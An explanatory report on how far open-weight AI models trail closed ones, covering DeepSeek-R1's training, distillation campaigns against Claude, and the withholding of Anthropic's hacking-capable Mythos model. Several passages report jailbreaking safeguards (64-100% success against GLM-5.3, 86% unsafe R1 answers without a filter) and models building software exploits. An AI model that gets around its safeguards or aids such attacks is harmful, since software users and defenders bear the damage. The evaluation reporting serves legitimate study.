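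The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. The lag is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The table's figures for both come from the same method, which counts the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each of a series of scores, usually 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, by accident or on purpose, or on very similar tasks. This is harder to do when the questions are secret.

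This suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes the same of the top Chinese companies, which like to appear close behind the leaders. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to this alone. He finds their models less robust in use than the best closed ones, for instance on long texts, but not fundamentally different.

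The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use open-weight Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can make a model perform worse than it should. Some of these tests are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and that access could make closed models look better than they are.

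A simpler explanation for the short lags on the Artificial Analysis index is that yaroslavvb measures the lag on the day a new open-weight model sets a record. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, equalled a version of GPT-5 that was 3.4 months old. If no better open-weight model appears for two months, the lag grows to 5.4 months. Epoch's May figure includes that waiting time because it averages the lag over every day.

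The index also uses today's hardest tests for models of every age. Older models score very low on these, so their ranking is partly noise. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is 9.8 months behind on this index, but only about three and a half months behind on Epoch's.

Researchers disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. By their measure, the time has roughly halved with each era, to 8.5 months for reasoning models and then to between 4.8 and 6 months for agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. In contrast, the count across public and private benchmarks shows that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

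Both findings depend heavily on how one counts DeepSeek's R1, which came out 4.3 months after o1-preview. R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores on individual benchmarks, so the lag by benchmark count is 4.3 months at that point. On Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, R1 was still 12 points short, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025. If they had counted the first version as a match, the lag would have grown slightly in the latest era instead of halving. With so few eras to compare, the halving is weak evidence of a trend.

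None of these figures measures how useful a model is at work. Cloutier and colleagues scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. Lambert expects open-weight models to have more trouble with specialized work such as accounting, law and medicine, because its training data is more often private than programming data.

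A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months in general ability in 2026, and by perhaps eight to ten months on unfamiliar problems. The most precise-looking figures, such as 3.4 months, are the least suitable for judging a lead because they measure open-weight models at their best.

### Why developers open or close their weights

All these lags depend on someone choosing to publish a good model. A developer that does so gives up revenue to companies such as Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers. Fireworks was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Developers that make their money by selling access to their models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore keep their best ones closed. They also do so for safety and secrecy.

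Open release makes more sense for a company that doesn't rely on selling access to its models. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform. Sernau had described another benefit in a memo a year earlier. When outsiders build on a company's model, the company can put their improvements into its own products for free. Google had benefited this way from Android and Chrome. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when customers run its open-weight Qwen models on its servers.

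Open release also helps a lagging company win users, who may not pay for a second-best closed model but will try a free one. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, long argued that closed models were better, but Baidu published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025, after DeepSeek's free models became popular.

Companies often release an open-weight model and sell a better closed one. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index, while gpt-oss-120b scored 141, about the same as a small model OpenAI had been selling since January. Alibaba had already released an open-weight model that scored 146, so gpt-oss-120b did not shorten the lag between open-weight and closed models. Alibaba also offers some of its newer models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its own service.

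Meta has changed course more sharply. Its Llama models were open-weight, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the best American models of two months before. Publishing its weights would have cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on 20 April from 6 points to under 3, and the lag from five months to about two and a half, without any model getting better or worse.

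Open-weight models can therefore lag the leader by much longer than rival companies do. Meta was about two months behind the leaders in April 2026, whether or not it released its weights. The open-weight lag matters more to a hospital or a small country that cannot train its own models, because it determines how long they must rely on a company that can raise its prices or cut them off.

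## DeepSeek-R1: how a follower copies a leader

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI began selling o1-preview, the first reasoning model. R1 matched o1 on many tests, and DeepSeek published its weights and a long account of how it had trained them. A follower can catch up like this by working out the leader's method or by training on the leader's outputs. The leader can hinder the second approach by no longer selling access to its outputs, but it can't take back a method its rivals already know.

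### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and revealed the central idea behind it. Before answering, o1 writes out a long piece of intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make that reasoning more productive. Two graphs showed that o1's score on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model used more compute on each question. On the first attempt, GPT-4o solved 9% of the 2024 problems, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full version of o1, which was not yet on sale, solved 74%.

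OpenAI kept the training algorithm, the practice problems and the amount of compute secret. It published a few sample chains of thought but showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. Rivals knew what to build and that it would work, but they couldn't simply collect o1's full reasoning and train on it.

DeepSeek needed little more than two months to produce something comparable. In November 2024 an early version, R1-Lite, solved 52.5% of a set of advanced mathematics problems, against 44.6% for o1-preview, according to The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024). Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about level with the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for its December version of o1. R1 also roughly matched o1 in programming contests and at fixing bugs in real software.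 It was behind on PhD-level science questions, with 71.5% against o1's 75.7%, and far behind on short factual questions, with 30% against 47%. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after R1's training, it scored 75% against o1's 80%, so it had not just memorized old answers.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model that it had already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. DeepSeek first turned it into an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. Each round of training used 32 questions and had four steps:

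1. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. Its only instruction is to give its reasoning first and its answer second, between set markers.
2. A program scores the attempts. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Attempts also earn credit for keeping to the format.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group: advantage = (score − average score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 scores.
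4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that text from attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and text from the others less likely. It caps the size of each adjustment and penalizes drift away from a recent version of the model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

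DeepSeek had devised this algorithm, group relative policy optimization, to save compute. The usual alternative trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. DeepSeek's algorithm uses the group's average score instead.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 rounds of training, although nobody had shown it how to reason. Its answers grew longer, and it went back over its work more often. The word "wait" was almost absent early on but became common after round 8,000.

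R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language. It used that model to write solutions, kept the correct ones, and trained on about 600,000 of them plus 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. A final round of reinforcement learning covered both helpfulness and reasoning.

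This recipe needs a strong base model. When DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores hardly improved. The recipe also needs tasks whose answers a program can check. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek had another model score the answers. Guo and colleagues found that long training on these scores raised them while performance on programming problems fell.

It is unclear how much R1 gained from OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether its method works without o1's reasoning, DeepSeek applied it to a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1's public release. The model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. The method therefore works without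 copying o1, but the test doesn't show how much V3-Base gained from OpenAI's text.

### What R1 cost and what others could do with it

Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and, more speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10^25. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little additional compute, so the tenfold difference is a rough guess. Most of R1's compute went into V3-Base, which has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3-Base.

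The usually quoted costs for R1 are too low because they cover only parts of the work. DeepSeek lists R1's cost as $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour. This covers the reinforcement learning and the example data but not V3-Base or trial runs on a smaller model. The better-known figure of $5.6 million is for training V3 and leaves out the research that led up to it. If final training runs made up as small a share of DeepSeek's research spending as they did of Z.ai's and MiniMax's, its total cost was several times higher.

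DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The license also made up for DeepSeek's shortage of chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes how Chinese developers could not serve all their users, while hosting companies abroad could get the chips and run the models. DeepSeek also shared its training method and a list of approaches that had failed, such as scoring each step of the model's reasoning.

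People who download R1 can also run it without the filter that DeepSeek recommends for services built on it. When DeepSeek used known tricks to get harmful answers out of R1, 86% of the responses were unsafe without the filter and 4% with it.

### Inventing and reproducing methods

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho asks whether a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up for the difference by inventing better methods, reproducing the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs. A discovery that makes everyone's compute twice as effective leaves the gap at tenfold, so each route narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

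A company short of compute has a strong reason to invent ways of saving it, and it loses less when a risky training run fails. But testing a method at scale takes compute, and some methods, including the Transformer design behind nearly all language models, save more compute on larger models. The leaders can also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google invented the Transformer and OpenAI the reasoning model, and Ho thinks companies with more compute probably have the advantage in inventing new methods.

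Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models at the Allen Institute for AI, came to a similar view after visiting China's main AI companies. In Shao's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert describes them as fast followers, which take an idea someone else has proved and make it as good and cheap as they can.

Reproducing a method is much easier than inventing it, and the news that it works persuades followers to put effort into it. For example, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, built a rival within seven months. The rival scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the training compute. Ho has also heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's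 announcement.

He still doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. Followers also still have to run some experiments of their own, as MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending shows.

Knowledge also flows both ways between leaders and followers. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French company with far less compute, but many others have left universities for the big companies. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers but keeps most of its own research private. A follower can still learn more from a leader than the leader learns from it, because the leader knows more, but the leader can narrow that advantage by publishing little and reading what others publish.

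### How distillation works

In its original form, distillation trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. If the teacher gives "Paris" a 90% chance and "Lyon" 6%, the student learns both numbers. Followers can usually see only the finished text from a rival's model, so they use a simpler version. They send the teacher many questions, collect its answers (with the reasoning, if they can get it), and throw out the wrong ones. They then train the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, as in pretraining.

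Training a student model on a teacher's worked solutions can take far less compute than reinforcement learning, which depends on the student finding a right answer by itself. If a weak model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 attempts will include a success less than 2% of the time. A worked solution gives the student something to learn from every time.

DeepSeek tested this by training smaller open-weight models on its 800,000 examples from R1. The examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, tiny compared with the 14.8 trillion in V3-Base's pretraining. The table shows the percentage of problems that R1 and four of the smaller models, all based on Alibaba's Qwen models, solved on the first attempt.

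| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | PhD-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Smaller students keep less of the teacher's ability, and the loss varies greatly between tests. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but on the science questions it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o scored 50%. The two smallest students also had an advantage in mathematics, because DeepSeek started them from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized in the subject.

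DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning alone on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 rounds, the model scored 47% on the AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled version. Guo and colleagues describe the distillation as ordinary training on text, though Ho assumed in a note that it used the teacher's full probabilities. Because text was enough, the result is relevant to any follower that can buy answers from a stronger model.

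Distillation is the only one of the three routes that clearly favours the follower, because a leader has little to learn from a weaker model's answers. Ho finds that it can cut the compute needed for a good score by a factor of a hundred or more on one mathematics test, but only by a factor of several on the science questions. Evidence on general ability is limited. He guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it, and warns that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in real use.

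### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was investigating whether DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models, as Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reported. In February 2026 the company told American lawmakers that Chinese companies were trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026).

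Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. The token counts below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Lambert has suggested.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, roughly | Main targets |
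|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and the use of software tools |

The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary ones. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is a way to get training data when the real reasoning is hidden. It also had Claude grade answers for its reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

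Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records. It also used the accusations to argue for export controls on chips.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Moonshot has since denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, which it credits to changes in the model's design. The Straits Times reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had told the American government that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against outright theft. Some Americans in the industry were also unworried by distillation. In 2025 Naveen Rao, then a vice president at the software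 company Databricks, compared it to carmakers buying and examining one another's engines.

It is harder to establish how much the data helped than whether the companies collected it. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial" but could not put a number on them. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens, about what MiniMax may have collected, could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. But he points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. By the same estimate, DeepSeek collected only about a third as much text from Claude as it had used to teach R1's students. That amount could help with a few skills but could hardly account for all of a model's abilities.

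### Countermeasures

Anthropic responded by tightening identity checks and using software that looks for signs of distillation in its traffic, such as thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. It also shared its findings with other AI companies and cloud providers, and began working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

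The reported campaigns nevertheless grew. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), in September 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing its customers' questions to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Some of the growth may reflect better detection.

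That month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They advised developers to watch for accounts that run at full capacity from the first day, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Altering answers could also affect honest customers, who would get worse answers if a developer wrongly suspected them.

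The agencies claimed that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But their evidence on R1 is weak, because most of the models they list as sources for R1 and V3 came out after R1 and could have contributed only to later updates. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5, seven months after R1.

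Chinese developers reportedly slowed down when distillation became harder, which is better evidence that it is more than a minor convenience. In late November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cited unnamed people who said that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot and helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. New American limits on renting chips threatened further delays, but Z.ai had already missed its planned schedule.

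### If the leader stops selling access

Distillation alone cannot take a follower past the leader, because the teacher has no correct answers to problems it cannot solve. A student can learn from several teachers and gain a better mix of skills than any one of them, but it still needs another way to solve problems that none of them can. Guo and colleagues conclude that solving those problems takes stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which need compute. Distillation can bring a follower to the point where its own reinforcement learning starts to work, since the model then solves enough problems to learn from. From there, overtaking a leader with ten times the compute would probably take a discovery that the leader had missed.

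The follower also has to wait until the leader puts a model on sale. MiniMax switched to Anthropic's new model within a day, but it still had to collect that model's answers and train on them while Anthropic worked on the next one.

A leader can lengthen this wait by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to chosen customers. But it loses revenue, and followers can still learn from older models and other companies' models. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, found its defences too strong and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6. Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use. Cutting off the supply would therefore require all the companies near the frontier to take part, and each could earn money by continuing to sell.

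Withholding a model also does little to protect the method behind it. If OpenAI had kept o1 in-house but published the same announcement, DeepSeek could still have run its reinforcement learning on V3-Base. To protect the method, OpenAI would have had to say nothing about it and keep the people who knew it from leaving, as Parliament tried to keep Britain's mechanics from emigrating.

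## Claude Mythos and GLM-5.3: withholding a model

In April 2026 Anthropic let only selected organizations use its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into software. In June the American government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Yet less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download a Chinese model that came close to it on some tests.

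### From April to August 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, in which selected partners used the model to find and fix flaws in important software (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). The partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. It describes the model as the first that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to do something the software should not allow. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start.

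On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking. It also had a less powerful model, Fable 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then cut off all its customers from both models, Americans included, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

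The next day, 13 June, Z.ai offered its new GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers, and on 16 June it published the weights (Willison, 2026). Z.ai must have trained the model before the American order, but the timing helped it. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported that the shutdown had raised doubts about whether customers could rely on American AI.

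The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", meaning the danger that they would reach the wrong users. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and let selected security partners use the model first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying weights for safety. On 23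 November Z.ai began selling access to GLM-5.4 but again held back the weights until it had finished its safety work.

### GLM-5.2 was still well behind

Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, which ranged in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of a specialist with ten years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

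AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up.

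The gap in ability, though, may not have shrunk. AISI tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human would need. The Decoder reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and had revised the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. A follower eight months behind can manage tasks half as long as the leader's at the older rate, while a follower five and a half months behind can manage tasks about 44% as long at the newer rate.

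The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model earns up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how powerful an exploit it builds. CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles. GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview on both, but GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, beat Mythos Preview on the puzzles.

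Some security commentators still said in June that the follower had caught up. SecureWorld's *Alert*, for example, put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting flaws. This is compatible with CAISI's scores, because finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months).

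Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Partners using the model reported many more of them, but they may have spent more on looking. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already run several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. It had a clearer advantage in sorting real flaws from harmless ones, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by building an exploit.

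### GLM-5.3 came much closer

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on two tests of exploit building. On the first, ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). These rates are much lower than CAISI's scores because CAISI also gave credit for partial progress. The second test used 100 randomly chosen tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark. GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never fully succeeded.

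Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the tests don't show that Mythos Preview was still ahead. They suggest that Z.ai made a large jump in two months. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, but admitting that a free model nearly equals its own restricted one does little to help its sales.

Other evaluators put GLM-5.3 further back. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it scored where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that would be January or February, before Mythos Preview came out in April. CAISI estimated a lag of about four months, which would be April. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports this estimate and tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3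 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 long attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

Irregular also tested how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws in open-source code. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model may therefore do worse on private software it has never seen.

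The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up in building single exploits but was further behind in long, many-step attacks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch had judged in June that the best models were already close to the highest meaningful score on that test.

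The leaders had also improved their models by December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a new simulated network that AISI built with stronger protections and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup made the attack easier. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies, but better evidence of how much the best closed models had improved.

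Followers can partly make up for weaker models by charging less. The testing company Vals compared a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with an open-weight DeepSeek model on two simulated break-ins. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that OpenAI's model met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73%. Each attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek's for the price of one with OpenAI's. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Extra attempts may help less there if the weaker model keeps getting stuck at the same point.

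### How withholding could lengthen a lead

A limited release makes a model harder to distil, because a few dozen known partners are much easier to monitor for suspicious use than millions of customers. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House claimed that models built by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1.

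Z.ai came close to matching Mythos Preview at building exploits, although Anthropic had never put that model on sale. According to Axios, Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments. This sounds much like the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, and hacking suits that method because a program can check whether an exploit works. Withholding a model's outputs probably better protects skills that are hard to check automatically, such as legal judgement or running a long research project. Z.ai may also have learned from other American models, and nobody knows how much faster it would have progressed with access to Mythos.

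Anthropic also helped its rivals by publishing Mythos Preview's results, which showed them what was possible, as OpenAI had done with o1. It had little choice if it wanted to explain to software companies why they should hurry.

The other benefit of withholding a model is that the developer can use it privately, for its own products and security and for research on its next model, on chips that would otherwise serve customers. Project Glasswing was a compromise between private use and ordinary sales, since Anthropic kept some customers and still knew who they were.

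The government's order did less to protect the lead. It kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for 19 days, but it also took the model away from American customers and had no effect on Z.ai's chips, staff or existing data. The order showed that the American government could take the leading company's best products off the market with a letter, so Anthropic's lead gave it little protection from its own government.

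### The gap between internal and public models

Withholding also makes the lead harder to measure. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, uses it privately and starts selling it in April. A follower finishes an equally good model in August and releases it at once. Comparing release dates gives a lag of four months, but the follower finished seven months after the leader.

Tech Jack Solutions points out that Epoch AI's general estimate of four months for 2026 leaves out the closed developers' unreleased models. In CAISI's ExploitBench scores in June, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the table, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview. A comparison limited to generally available models would have shown about half the gap.

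Even tests of the restricted model could be misleading, because Anthropic had made more than one version. Epoch found that some early comparisons used an internal version of Mythos Preview from before April, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received was much stronger, so people who concluded from those comparisons that OpenAI had already caught up were wrong about the model in use.

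Followers can also hold models back. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before it published the weights, so part of the measured lag was a choice. If Chinese developers start withholding models for months, release dates could make them look further behind than they are. For now, release dates probably mostly make them look closer than they are.

Capability tests can also overstate what ordinary customers can do with the leader's models. CAISI turned off some safeguards when it tested closed models for hacking ability, because the versions customers use block many hacking requests. A weaker open-weight model that never refuses may therefore be more useful to someone without special permission.

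### Who should get the head start?

The security case for withholding a model is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organizations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Once customers install the repair for a flaw, they stay protected from it even after a rival AI developer catches up.

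It is unclear how much of this depended on Mythos. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws given that much spending. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many such flaws without the most advanced models.

A paper summarized by Mediafax compares 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic bars from the project. The Glasswing companies disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large companies from outside China. Anthropic chose the Glasswing companies, and they may have been improving faster than others anyway.

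A developer cannot undo an open release. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Speed matters because a security fix protects users only after they install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, says that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week.

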